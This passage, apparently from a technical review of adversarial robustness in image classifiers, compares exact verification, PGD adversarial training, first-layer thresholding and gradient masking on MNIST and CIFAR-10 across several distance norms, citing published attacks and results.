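| CIFAR-10 C | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The largest exact distance therefore grew by a factor of about 2.5 on MNIST and between 1.3 and 2 on CIFAR-10. These rough figures cover only the most robust images, and the averages may have grown by more or less. The increases are still too large to be an artefact, because the distances are exact.

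The plots also include an undefended network, which the results of Tjeng and colleagues do not. The scale of the plot for the undefended MNIST A network ends before 0.10, so nearly every image must have an adversarial example within that distance. The PGD-trained fully connected network of Tjeng and colleagues resists every possible attack at 0.1 on 90.26% of images. Weak attacks do not explain any of this difference, but training may not explain all of it, because the networks also differ in size (100 hidden units against 400).

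### Unsolved images, weak classifiers and small limits

Marro and Lombardi excluded images for which MIPVerify had not found the exact distance. If attacks did unusually badly on those images, the overshoot in the table would be too low. According to their paper, MIPVerify solved only 56.3% of images on the undefended CIFAR-10 B network and 58.9% on the PGD-trained one. Excluding that many images would be a serious weakness. Marro's thesis gives 98.6% and 97.3% for the same two networks, although its overshoot figures are identical to the paper's.

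Arithmetic supports the thesis's figures over the paper's. Both works report that on the PGD-trained CIFAR-10 B network, the attacks came within 1/255 of the exact distance for 97.69% of the solved images. The paper's share of solved images would mean that MIPVerify solved 1,336, but no whole number out of 1,336 gives 97.69%. With the thesis's share, it solved 2,208, and 2,157 of those is 97.69%. The same check distinguishes the two versions for eight of the twelve undefended and plain PGD-trained networks, and it supports the thesis every time.

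The paper's shares are therefore probably wrong, and the excluded images matter much less than those shares would imply. By the thesis's count, the PGD-trained MNIST C network lost the largest share of images among these twelve networks, 10.7%. If the attacks had overshot by 50% on those images and had done no worse than usual on the undefended network, the inflation for that design would be about 8% instead of 4%.

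Low accuracy is a bigger limitation. The undefended CIFAR-10 networks classify only 48% to 56% of unmodified images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the wide network of Mądry and colleagues. Marro and Lombardi define distance by a change in the network's answer, even if the original answer was wrong, so a large share of the CIFAR-10 distances may measure how hard it is to change a wrong answer. PGD training also lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 5.1 percentage points on MNIST and 2.7 to 4.5 on CIFAR-10. Distance can be misleading without accuracy. On CIFAR-10, some exact distances for the networks with pruning and the extra loss term reached about 0.14, far beyond those of the other networks, but these networks classified only 32% to 37% of images correctly.

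The training limits were small too. They were 0.05 on MNIST and 2/255 on CIFAR-10, compared with the usual 0.3 and 8/255. Smaller limits leave less opportunity for masking, and PGD missed more adversarial examples at larger limits in tests by Tjeng and colleagues. The 4% figure may therefore be too low for networks trained at the usual limits.

### Why exact computation does not scale

Researchers used such small networks because exact verification can take time that grows exponentially with the number of ReLU units. Better software can make larger networks feasible to verify, but it probably can't remove the exponential growth. Marro and Lombardi proved that finding adversarial examples is NP-complete by showing that a ReLU network can compute any logical formula. In outline, each pixel stands for a true-or-false variable, and the network changes its answer if the formula is true. An adversarial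 example then exists exactly when some assignment of the variables makes the formula true. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve the satisfiability of logical formulas, a famously hard problem, just as fast.

Marro and Lombardi also proved that training a robust network is harder than attacking one in the worst case. Finding weights that make a network robust at even a single image is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class conjectured to be strictly harder than NP. They offer this as one reason attacks so often defeat new defences, since the weights have to withstand every allowed change. However, the proofs use specially constructed networks, and trained networks may be easier.

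In practice, verification time depends mostly on how many units could switch within the allowed change. The PGD-trained convolutional network of Tjeng and colleagues has 4,804 ReLU units, of which an average of 546 could switch at a limit of 0.1. Verification took 136 seconds per image. A network of the same design, trained to minimise a proven upper bound on its loss, had 121 such units and took 3.5 seconds. The verifier could also rule out more wrong labels in advance on this network, an average of 6.6 compared with 3.1 on the PGD-trained one.

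Tjeng and colleagues verified a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units at a perturbation limit of 8/255, taking 15 seconds per image on average. Training had kept all but about 1,900 of the units from switching between active and inactive, which made verification easier, but the network classified only 27% of unmodified images correctly.

The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is a much harder case than the PGD-trained convolutional network. It has twice as many filters in each convolutional layer, ten times as many units in its hidden layer and a limit of 0.3 instead of 0.1.

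### Certified bounds on larger networks

For larger networks, many verifiers solve only the relaxed problem, without fixing the switches. The tightest way to relax a single ReLU unit is to allow any output between the unit's true output and a straight line above it:

max(0, z) ≤ r ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

This relaxation gave 0.107 instead of 0.125 in the two-pixel example, an underestimate of about 14% from relaxing a single unit. In a deep network, looseness in one layer widens the input ranges of the next, so the errors build up.

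*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* shows a limit shared by a large family of fast verifiers, which relax the network one layer at a time. None of them can give a tighter bound than the exact solution of the problem with the best relaxation of each layer. Computing that solution on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks took more than 22 CPU-years and barely improved on an existing fast method, so PGD's upper bounds were still 1.5 to 5 times the certified lower bounds. Verifiers that combine relaxation with branching can pass this limit, but branching makes the running time exponential again.

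The true distance could lie anywhere between the two bounds. On small networks, where exact verifiers can find it, it is much closer to the distance found by the attack. Marro and Lombardi's attacks overestimated the true distance by less than 9% on every network. Tjeng and colleagues compared exact distances with certified ones for 100 MNIST images on small undefended networks, and the best certified lower bound in L∞ was less than half the true distance. Certification was also loose on their PGD-trained fully connected network, where an earlier relaxation could prove only that the error at 0.1 was at most 15.41%, while the true error was 9.74%. So a wide gap between the bounds on a larger network is not in itself a sign of gradient masking.

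The gap between the lower and upper bounds limits what anyone can prove about the effect of training. Suppose PGD's upper bound is 4.2 times as large on the trained network as on the undefended one. A certified lower bound 1.5 times smaller than the trained network's upper bound would prove a gain of at least 2.8 times, but a lower bound 5 times smaller would prove no gain.

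## The published MNIST network under L∞ attack

The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues published is too large for the exact verifiers of the last two sections, so the evidence about it comes from attacks. In 2017 it classified 89.3% of test images correctly under their strongest attack at an L∞ limit of 0.3. By 2021, other researchers had reduced a twin network's accuracy to 88.0%. The claim of robustness at that limit has held up well, but much of the robustness is due to an unusual feature of MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all pure black or pure white.

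### The original results

Mądry and colleagues attacked the network directly and also with images computed on other networks. This table gives a selection of their results at ε = 0.3:

| Attack | Steps | Starting points | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD on the Carlini-Wagner loss | 40 | 1 | 94.0% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
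| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |
| PGD, transferred from a separately trained copy | 100 | 20 | 95.7% |
| FGSM, transferred from a different design | 1 | 1 | 95.4% |

An undefended network of the same design classifies 99.2% of unmodified images correctly, but only 6.4% under FGSM alone. Adversarial training therefore raises accuracy at this limit by more than 80 percentage points, even when the trained network faces a much stronger attack.

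The table also shows that the measured accuracy depends on the effort put into the attack. A single 40-step PGD run, as used in training, gives 93.2%, about four points too high. Extra starting points lowered accuracy more than extra steps did. Transferred FGSM images were slightly more effective than direct ones (95.4% accuracy against 95.6%), a faint sign of gradient masking near the original images, but direct PGD was far more effective than any transfer attack.

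### The challenge

In mid-2017, Mądry and colleagues invited other researchers to break a second network, which differed from the first only in its random starting weights. They released the design and training code but kept the weights secret, and published a hash of the weights file so that anyone could later verify the file. Entrants submitted altered versions of all 10,000 test images, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3.

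Entrants didn't have the weights, so they had to compute their adversarial images on substitute networks. Images computed on an undefended network left the published network's accuracy at 96.08% or higher. PGD against three adversarially trained copies at once lowered it to 93.54%. The best entry used a network trained to generate adversarial examples and lowered it to 92.76%. Mądry and colleagues had received about fifteen submissions by the 2018 version of their paper.

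They released the weights in October 2017 and opened a leaderboard for direct attacks the next month:

| Date | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | PGD, 100 steps, one run | 92.52% |
| November 2017 | PGD, 100 steps, 50 restarts | 89.62% |
| May 2018 | First-order attack on the difference between class scores | 88.85% |
| August 2018 | Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 88.79% |
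| February 2019 | Interval Attacks | 88.42% |
| August 2019 | MultiTargeted | 88.36% |
| October 2019 | First-order attack with quantised gradients | 88.32% |
| January 2020 | Square Attack | 88.25% |
| February 2020 | PGD with Output Diversified Initialization | 88.13% |
| February 2020 | Adaptive Distributionally Adversarial Attack | 88.06% |
| October 2020 | PCROS Attack | 88.04% |
| August 2021 | Guided Local Attack | 88.00% |

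(The leaderboard dates the adaptive attack to 29 February 2019, a day that did not exist. The order of the scores points to 2020.)

Several of these attacks changed what PGD maximises. The May 2018 entry replaced cross-entropy with the margin by which a well-chosen wrong class outscores the correct one. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) extended this approach in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* with MultiTargeted, which targets the wrong classes one at a time and keeps any attack that succeeds.

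*Distributionally Adversarial Attack* (Zheng, Chen and Ren, 2018) describes an attack in which each image's update also depends on the other images. It is designed to move the whole set away from the original data as well as to raise the loss. A single run lowered the first network's accuracy to about 90.5%, compared with about 92.5% for a single run of PGD. With 50 restarts, accuracy fell to 88.7% on the first network and 88.79% on the second, so the random starting weights made almost no difference here. Schott and colleagues cited the 88.79% in 2018 as the state of the art on MNIST.

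Other attacks searched in better places. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) observes that random changes to the pixels often produce nearly the same output. Its method, Output Diversified Initialization, instead picks a random direction in the space of class scores and takes two gradient steps to move the output that way before the attack begins. On a robust CIFAR-10 network, this raised the average distance between the outputs at different starting points from 0.38 to 6.41. Interval Attacks combine gradients with bounds on the network's outputs across a region.

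*Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (2019), which introduced Interval Attacks, compared the losses reached from 100,000 random starting points and concluded that PGD is not the ultimate first-order attack. This counts against Mądry and colleagues' conjecture about PGD, although the practical effect on their network was small.

The true robust accuracy may be somewhat below 88.0%. The leaderboard scores each submission separately, so the top entry's score does not count images on which only a lower-ranked attack succeeded. No one on the leaderboard has proved that attacks cannot succeed on the remaining images, either. But the attacks differ widely in method, and one uses no gradients, so they are unlikely to have all missed a large number of adversarial examples for the same reason.

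### Thresholds in the first layer

The network is small enough for its weights to be inspected by eye, and Mądry and colleagues did this in an appendix. A filter in the first convolutional layer normally takes a weighted sum over a small patch of the image. The trained network uses only three of its 32 filters, and each of the three has a single non-zero weight. A filter with one weight looks at one pixel at a time, so with the ReLU unit that follows it computes

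max(0, αx − β),

where x is the pixel's value and α and β are constants. For a positive α, the output is zero for every pixel darker than β/α. The first layer thus passes on three copies of the image, each cut off at a different brightness.

Suppose, for illustration, that the cut-off is 0.35 and α is 1. An attacker with a limit of 0.3 can brighten a black pixel to 0.3, but the output stays at zero, so the change doesn't affect the rest of the network. Darkening a white pixel to 0.7 lowers its output from 0.65 to 0.35. This filter therefore protects the black background completely, but the later layers still have to handle changes to the strokes.

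A hard threshold at 0.5 would protect both black and white pixels, because the attack can raise a black pixel only to 0.3 and lower a white one only to 0.7. Only pixels that start between 0.2 and 0.8 can cross the threshold.

This can raise the minimal distance a lot. Imagine a classifier that adds up 100 pixels, all black in a given image, and changes its answer when the sum reaches 10. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 is enough, so the L∞ distance is 0.1. If the classifier first rounds each pixel to 0 or 1, brightening them all by 0.49 doesn't change the answer, and the distance becomes 0.5. This gain is real, unlike the gain from fine rounding in the earlier two-pixel example, but it is specific to the L∞ norm. Raising ten pixels to 0.5 now changes the answer, so the L1 distance falls from 10 to 5.

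Mądry and colleagues also found that the weights in the second layer were sparser and covered a wider range than in an undefended network, and that only filters that read the three active copies mattered. In the output layer, both adversarially trained networks had very unequal bias terms for the ten digits, in much the same pattern. A plausible reason is that some digits are easier to fake, so the trained network requires more evidence to predict them.

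The network learned all of these features in training. When Mądry and colleagues built the same features by hand into a network without adversarial training, simple PGD fooled it on every test image. The thresholds alone were evidently not enough to make a network robust, at least in the form they tested.

### Rounding the input of an ordinary network

Tramèr and colleagues had more success with a cruder version, which rounds each pixel to 0 or 1. They found that in an average MNIST image, over 80% of pixels are already exactly 0 or 1, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 can therefore alter at most about 47 of the 784 pixels in the rounded image. When they rounded the input of an ordinary convolutional network, with no adversarial training, its error rate under an iterative version of FGSM was at most 11.4%. Its accuracy was therefore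 at least 88.6%, about the same as the published network's.

This comparison is tentative because a better attack might do more damage to the rounded network than to the published one, which has already faced years of attacks. Rounding can mask gradients, and the 47 or so grey pixels lie mostly along the edges of the strokes, where they could matter.

In *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*, Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) rounded every MNIST pixel to black or white before the attack and trained a network on a certified bound instead of PGD examples, with limits that rose to 0.3. They proved that its error under attack was at most 3.00%, only slightly above its 2.35% error without an attack. On the original images, the same method could prove only that the error was at most 37.70%.

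Rounding and adversarial training also share a weakness. Tramèr and colleagues rotated the test digits by 20 degrees, which on its own caused less than 5% error, and then ran the iterative attack at 0.3. Both the rounded network and the network of Mądry and colleagues fell to 65% accuracy. When they also flipped five random pixels per image, both networks fell below 50%.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives a theoretical reason why thresholding works so well on data like this. It analyses a simple two-class model in which every pixel is either −1 or +1. Each class has a template, the exact opposite of the other's, and each pixel of an image matches its class's template with probability ½ + τ. If τ is not too small relative to the number of pixels d, a single training image is enough to learn a linear classifier with at most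 1% error.

Robustness is much harder for linear classifiers in this model, because the number of training images they need grows almost in proportion to d. But if the classifier first replaces every pixel by its sign, any L∞ change smaller than 1 (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) disappears, and one training image is again enough. In a second model, with normally distributed pixels, Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learning method needs more data to be robust, and that this need grows roughly with √d.

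Schmidt and colleagues then tested thresholding on real images by replacing the first layer of a network with two fixed filters, max(0, x − t) and max(0, 1 − x − t). The first outputs zero for pixels close to black, and the second outputs zero for pixels close to white. On MNIST, ordinary training with t = 0.1 gave nearly state-of-the-art robustness at ε = 0.1. With adversarial training, the filters reduced the number of training images needed for good robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the filters made no significant difference. They conjectured that thresholding is how many of the successful defences on MNIST work.

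### Greyer digits and more contrasted photographs

If the robustness depends on black and white pixels, it should decline when the digits become greyer. Ding and colleagues tested this by blurring the edges of the strokes with an averaging filter of increasing width. They also did the reverse to CIFAR-10, pushing every colour value towards 0 or 1, whichever was nearer. For each version of the data, they trained a new network with PGD and tested it on images of the same kind, with perturbation limits of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

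| Dataset version | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy without attack, PGD training | Accuracy under PGD, PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rounded to black and white | 98.5% | 98.9% | 98.1% |
| MNIST, original | 99.3% | 99.2% | 95.1% |
| MNIST, blurred with a width of 5 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 89.6% |
| MNIST, blurred with a width of 8 | 99.0% | 97.9% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10, original | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
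| CIFAR-10, contrast level 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| CIFAR-10, contrast level 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| CIFAR-10, all values 0 or 1 | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

An ordinary network recognised the blurred digits as easily as the originals, but robust accuracy fell by 12 percentage points. The effect was larger on CIFAR-10, where robust accuracy nearly doubled at contrast level 16 while ordinary accuracy hardly changed. Clothing images from the Fashion-MNIST dataset showed the same pattern. With PGD training, robust accuracy was 65.3% on the original greyscale images and 86.6% on versions reduced to outlines, even though the outlines were harder to classify without an attack.

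These figures come from single PGD attacks of 10 or 40 steps, so they are probably several points too high. But this error could explain the whole pattern only if it were very uneven across the figures.

Ding and colleagues could not settle on an explanation. Pixels at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction, which leaves the attacker less room, but robust accuracy hardly changed on most versions when they let the attack leave the valid range. Rounding also moves the classes further apart. To test whether this was the cause, they reduced the contrast of the rounded digits until the classes were as close as in the MNIST version blurred with a width of 5. Robustness was still 98.5%, compared with 89.6% for the blurred digits. Quadrupling the network's width raised robust accuracy on the most blurred digits only from 83.1% to 83.8%.

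Thresholding fits the contrast result well. The reduced-contrast digits have pixel values of 0.105 and 0.895, and a change of 0.3 still cannot push either across 0.5. Blurring creates grey pixels that can cross. Thresholding predicts better than the distance between classes which versions should be robust, but this does not prove that the networks used thresholds.

Measured by minimal L∞ distance, the published network is far more robust than an undefended one, and the simplicity of its thresholds does not change that. A threshold that cancels a change of 0.3 cancels it for every attack, including ones not yet invented. However, MNIST offers an unusually easy way to be robust in L∞, so success there is weak evidence about other images. Adversarial training still found the thresholds and made them work where the hand-built version failed. The network also kept 83.1% accuracy on the most blurred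 digits, although even those have black areas away from the strokes, where a threshold would still help.

### The sharp fall beyond 0.3

Mądry and colleagues noticed that accuracy under PGD drops sharply soon after the limit passes the 0.3 used in training. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, measured the drop on the first 1,000 test images with four kinds of attack. The table gives the lowest accuracy that any of them reached at each limit:

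| Limit, undefended network | Accuracy | Limit, PGD-trained network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 91.9% | 0.2 | 93.7% |
| 0.05 | 74.6% | 0.25 | 91.1% |
| 0.07 | 40.4% | 0.3 | 87.2% |
| 0.09 | 12.8% | 0.325 | 64.2% |
| 0.11 | 2.4% | 0.35 | 11.7% |

Raising the limit from 0.3 to 0.35 lowers the trained network's accuracy by 75.5 percentage points. Thresholds would produce such a sharp drop, because the black pixels are useless to an attacker until the limit exceeds the cut-off, when hundreds of them become useful at once.

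The trained network is still more robust despite its sharp drop in accuracy beyond 0.3, because the undefended network loses nearly all its accuracy by 0.11. Croce and Hein's attack, which looks for the smallest successful change, needed an average L∞ change of 0.066 on the undefended network and 0.326 on the trained one, about five times as much. The true ratio may be a little lower, because this attack was weaker than PGD on the trained network just beyond 0.3. At 0.325, it left 81.3% accuracy, while PGD left 64.7%.

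But accuracy drops so steeply just above 0.3 that the figure at 0.3 is sensitive to small errors in the measured distance. If every adversarial example found at 0.325 had a counterpart about 8% closer, accuracy at 0.3 would be 64% instead of 87%. Attacks made errors of up to about that size on the small PGD-trained MNIST networks that Marro and Lombardi verified. The leaderboard is the best evidence against such errors on the published network, because its entrants searched at exactly 0.3 and reduced accuracy very little after 2017.

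## Minimal distances of the published MNIST network in three norms

The published MNIST network is far harder to fool than an undefended one at an L∞ limit of 0.3. Schott and colleagues measured its minimal distances in three norms. Its median L∞ distance was about four times that of an undefended network, but its median L2 distance was only slightly larger. In L0 it was easier to fool than the undefended network, and changing four pixels was enough to fool it on half of the test images.

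### Median distances in L∞, L2 and L0

Schott and colleagues ran nine attacks in L∞, ten in L2 and two in L0, and kept the smallest successful change for each image. Some attacks followed gradients, some estimated the slopes by making small changes to the input, and some transferred images from other networks or added random noise. Two used only the network's final answer:

- **The Boundary Attack** starts from an image that the network already misclassifies. It moves towards the original in small random steps and keeps only those that leave the answer wrong.
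- **The Pointwise Attack**, which Schott and colleagues introduced, turns random pixels black or white until the answer changes. It then restores the changed pixels one at a time wherever the answer stays wrong, and stops when it can restore no more.

The table gives the median distances. The "rounded" network rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying and had no adversarial training. Schott and colleagues designed the two ABS ("analysis by synthesis") networks. Each has a separate generative model of each digit and chooses the digit whose model best accounts for the image.

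| Network | Accuracy without attack | L∞ | L2 | L0 (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 99.1% | 0.08 | 1.1 | 9 |
| Rounded | 98.5% | 0.34 | 0.9 | 11 |
| Published, PGD-trained | 98.8% | 0.34 | 1.4 | 4 |
| ABS | 99.0% | 0.23 | 2.3 | 22 |
| ABS with rounding | 99.0% | 0.44 | 1.3 | 36 |

All these distances are upper bounds, and the L0 ones are the least certain because they come from only two attacks, neither of which uses gradients. A better attack might fool the undefended network with fewer than nine pixels. However, both attacks had to change more pixels to fool the undefended network than the adversarially trained one. With random black and white pixels alone, the median was 44 pixels for the undefended network and 13.5 for the adversarially trained one.

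The undefended network also has a different design, with four convolutional layers and a different activation function, so training may not explain the whole difference. A later comparison of networks with the same design, described below, also found almost no gain outside L∞.

The medians suggest that training changed the kind of attack that works best. A change spread evenly over n pixels is √n times as large in L2 as in L∞. By that rule, a change with the median size in both norms would cover about 190 pixels on the undefended network and 17 on the trained one. These counts are rough because the attacks in each norm found different adversarial examples. But they are consistent with the results for the small network that Carlini and colleagues checked with Reluplex, where the L∞ distance rose severalfold and there was little evidence that the L1 distance rose.

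### Why a limit of 0.3 flatters the trained network

The rounded network has the same median L∞ distance as the published one, 0.34, but at a limit of 0.3 its accuracy is 64%, compared with 88% for the published network. The published network therefore loses more accuracy between 0.3 and 0.34, 38 percentage points compared with 14.

The PGD training objective at 0.3 favours moving adversarial examples just beyond 0.3, but not moving them further. Many of the published network's distances therefore lie slightly above the limit, and a test at exactly 0.3 counts all those images as safe. The ABS network with rounding looks worse than the published network at 0.3, with 77% accuracy, but its median distance is 0.44. Schott and colleagues note that a limit of 0.35 would have strongly favoured it.

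The rounded network's 64% is also well below the 88.6% or more that Tramèr and colleagues measured with one kind of attack, although the comparison is imperfect because the networks differ. Rounding seems to match adversarial training in median distance but not in accuracy at 0.3.

### An L2 distance that was too large

Mądry and colleagues also tested their network in L2. According to Schott and colleagues, the resulting plot implied a median L2 distance above 5. The Boundary Attack found a median of 1.4, so the gradient attack had overestimated it by a factor of at least 3.5.

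The results for individual attacks show what went wrong. The last two columns give accuracy at an L2 limit of 1.5.

| L2 attack | Median, undefended | Median, trained | Accuracy, undefended | Accuracy, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1.1 | 4.8 | 13% | 88% |
| PGD with estimated gradients | 1.1 | 3.4 | 37% | 88% |
| DeepFool | 1.2 | 9.0 | 18% | 91% |
| Transferred images | 1.1 | 3.7 | 14% | 94% |
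| Gaussian noise | 5.2 | 5.4 | 96% | 96% |
| Pointwise Attack | 3.4 | 1.9 | 91% | 71% |
| Boundary Attack | 1.2 | 1.4 | 21% | 37% |
| Best of all ten | 1.1 | 1.4 | 8% | 35% |

Adversarial training appears to increase the median distance by a factor of 4.4 when measured with PGD alone, but the factor is 1.3 with the best of all the attacks. The gap in accuracy at a distance of 1.5 shrinks from 75 percentage points to 27, so nearly two thirds of it was an artefact of using PGD alone. On the adversarially trained network, DeepFool needed larger changes than random noise did, which is a clear sign of gradient masking.

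The L0 result alone rules out a median L2 distance above 5. Each pixel can change by at most 1, so changing four pixels gives an L2 distance of at most √4, or 2. If changing four pixels is enough to cause misclassification for half of the images, the median L2 distance cannot exceed 2.

Galloway, Taylor and Moussa (2018), in *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence*, accepted the L2 result and thought it followed from training in L∞, because the set of changes allowed at 0.3 includes some with an L2 length of up to 8.4 for an image of 784 pixels. However, some much shorter changes lie far outside that set, such as turning one black pixel white, which has an L2 length of only 1. Safety within 0.3 in L∞ guarantees safety only within 0.3 in L2.

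### How thresholds hide the gradient

Tramèr and Boneh, in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), traced the masking to the thresholds in the network's first layer, which pass on only the part of a pixel's brightness above a cut-off. An appendix to *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* gives approximate formulas for the three active filters of the network whose weights Mądry and colleagues had first kept secret:

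0.60 · max(0, x − 0.3), 1.34 · max(0, x − 0.3) and 0.86 · max(0, x − 0.7)

For a black pixel, all three filters have zero output and zero slope. Ignoring black pixels does not weaken PGD under an L∞ limit of 0.3, because no attack within that limit can raise them above the cut-off.

An attacker with an L2 limit of 1.5 could spread the change over the whole image, but each pixel would then move by only about 0.05, which the filters block. The attacker could also turn two black pixels white, a change of length 1.41, or raise nine black pixels to 0.5, a change of length 1.5. Both changes easily pass the cut-off, but the gradient gives no information about which black pixels to choose, because the loss stays flat until a pixel reaches 0.3.

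The Boundary and Pointwise Attacks avoid the problem by starting from an image that the network already misclassifies, where some pixels are past the cut-off, and then reducing its difference from the original image.

Tramèr and Boneh plotted the loss along two directions, one found by PGD and one by a gradient-free attack. The surface looked like steps, and the gradient-free attack succeeded in a direction perpendicular to PGD's. Another group had blamed the masking on the trained network's small gradients, but Tramèr and Boneh point out that small gradients would also weaken attacks in L∞, where PGD works well.

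They also trained their own networks with the design of Mądry and colleagues, so the undefended and defended versions are directly comparable. Each figure is the accuracy on 1,000 test images:

| Attack | Undefended | PGD-trained in L∞ |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, L2 limit 2 | 11.0% | 78.1% |
| Boundary Attack, L2 limit 2 | 31.0% | 14.0% |
| Best of three attacks in L2 | 8.5% | 11.3% |
| Gradient attack, L1 limit 10 | 13.0% | 66.9% |
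| Pointwise Attack, L1 limit 10 | 72.1% | 15.0% |
| Best of three attacks in L1 | 12.4% | 12.1% |

A researcher using PGD alone would report a gain of 67 percentage points in L2, but the best attacks reduce it to about 3. In L1, an apparent gain of 54 points disappears. Gradient attacks are stronger on the undefended network, so a researcher who chose attacks because they work well on ordinary networks would miss these overestimates.

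### Attacks in L1

The first attack on the published network outside L∞ came in 2017. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, used an attack called EAD, which looks for a change δ that minimises

c · f(x + δ) + β · ‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

Here f measures how far the image is from a confident wrong answer, and c and β are weights. The L1 term favours changes to few pixels. With β = 0, the formula reduces to the Carlini-Wagner attack in L2.

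Sharma and Chen computed adversarial examples on three undefended networks of the same design and tested them on the published network, without using its gradients. At a medium confidence setting, EAD succeeded on 94.5% of 1,000 images, with an average L1 change of 34.3. The Carlini-Wagner attack at the same setting succeeded on 71.3%, with an average of 51.0. PGD reached 99.9% only when each pixel could change by up to 0.8, and its average L1 change was 270.5. Sharma and Chen argue that such PGD images look much noisier than EAD's, even when the largest change to a pixel is similar, so L∞ alone is a poor measure of visible change.

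These sizes are far above the minimal distances, because an image computed on one network needs extra perturbation to fool another. The median L0 distance of four pixels found by Schott and colleagues gives a much tighter bound. Each pixel can change by at most 1, so the median L1 distance is at most 4.

Sharma and Chen tried training with a larger L∞ limit, so that the training attack could also make strong changes to single pixels, but the network failed to learn. After training at ε = 0.4, its accuracy was 11.35% both with and without an attack, compared with 98.16% without an attack after training at ε = 0.3. Ones make up 11.35% of the MNIST test set, so the network trained at 0.4 evidently answered "1" every time. Protection against strong changes to a few pixels therefore has to come from training in another norm.

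### Rotated and greyer digits

Some changes that people barely notice are large in every norm. Rotating a digit, for example, moves its edges and turns many black pixels white. Tramèr and colleagues had lowered the network's accuracy to 65% by rotating digits 20 degrees before an L∞ attack. Tramèr and Boneh searched all rotations up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to three pixels, without an L∞ attack. The worst combination for each image reduced accuracy to 0.0% for the undefended network and 0.2% for the L∞-trained network. A network trained on such rotations and shifts was 94.6% accurate against them but 0% accurate under an L∞ attack.

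Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, changed the digits more subtly, by reducing the contrast and in some versions also making the background greyer. The published network still classified at least 98.1% of the altered digits correctly. They then ran a Carlini-Wagner attack in L∞ starting from these images, sometimes with a limit below 0.3 to allow for the lower contrast.

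Their results follow closely from the thresholds. The third column below adds the first two to give the highest value that a black pixel can reach:

| Black pixels start at | Attack limit | Highest value reached | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (original digits) | 0.30 | 0.30 | 9.7% |
| 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 15.2% |
| 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 52.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 75.2% |
| 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 82.5% |
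| 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 95.5% |
| 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 99.95% |

Across their 13 MNIST results, the success rate never falls as the value in the third column rises. For example, on one digit the attack needed a change of 0.338 on the original, 0.229 when black pixels started at 0.10, and 0.129 when they started at 0.20. In each case the black pixels could reach about 0.33, slightly above the cut-off.

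A fixed cut-off at 0.3 is a simpler explanation for the MNIST failures than the one Zhang and colleagues give, and it explains why such a small change in the background has such a large effect. They argue that adversarial training protects only images close to the training data, and that the altered digits fall into "blind spots" between training images. That may well matter for photographs.

This result partly repeats the finding that the network's accuracy drops sharply beyond 0.3, because many of the final images are only slightly more than 0.3 away from an original test image. But a digit on a dark grey background is still a valid digit, and the minimal distance measured from that image is much smaller. Galloway and colleagues simply added the same amount to every pixel, without using gradients, and found offsets at which the adversarially trained network did worse than an undefended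 one.

### Does the method promise robustness in other norms?

Schott and colleagues describe the network as overfitted to L∞. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* calls this description "somewhat unfair", because the network does what Mądry and colleagues trained it to do. The usual defence of the method is similar: it is meant to give robustness only to the changes used in training. That defence is sound here, because the min-max objective contains only L∞ changes up to 0.3, and the network has held up well against those.

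The defence does not cover the L2 result, because Mądry and colleagues chose to test their network in L2 and published distances that were several times too large. The training objective did not require robustness in L2, but the measurement was still wrong, as they acknowledge in the revised version of their paper.

This also limits what we can conclude about the method from a good L∞ result. Training against PGD made the network more robust in that norm but only made it look more robust in the other two.

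### A trade-off between norms

Tramèr and Boneh proved that robustness in one norm can rule out robustness in another. Their example has two equally common classes, +1 and −1. Each input has d weak features and one strong feature, which is +1 or −1 and usually matches the class. Each weak feature is random, with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean shifted by a small amount η towards the class. A single weak feature is nearly useless, but with 784 of them and η = 0.071, the sign of their sum matches the class 97.7% of the time.

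An attacker has two options:

- With an L∞ limit of 2η, the attacker shifts every weak feature by 2η, so that together they look like the other class. The strong feature barely moves.
- With an L1 limit of 2, the attacker flips the strong feature from +1 to −1 or back. The weak features stay as they were.

After the L∞ attack, an input of class +1 has a strong feature that points to +1 and weak features that point to −1. An input of class −1 looks exactly the same after the L1 attack, so no classifier can tell the two apart. If a classifier labels such an input correctly in one case, it labels it incorrectly in the other. Its accuracies under the two attacks can therefore add up to at most 100%, an average of 50%, which a classifier could achieve by always giving the same answer.

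The proof applies to this artificial distribution, and Tramèr and Boneh say real data are much more complicated. The conflict seems less severe on MNIST. Both ABS networks had larger median distances than the undefended network in all three norms, though Schott and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of usable gradients may have given the ABS networks an unfair advantage.

### Training against several norms

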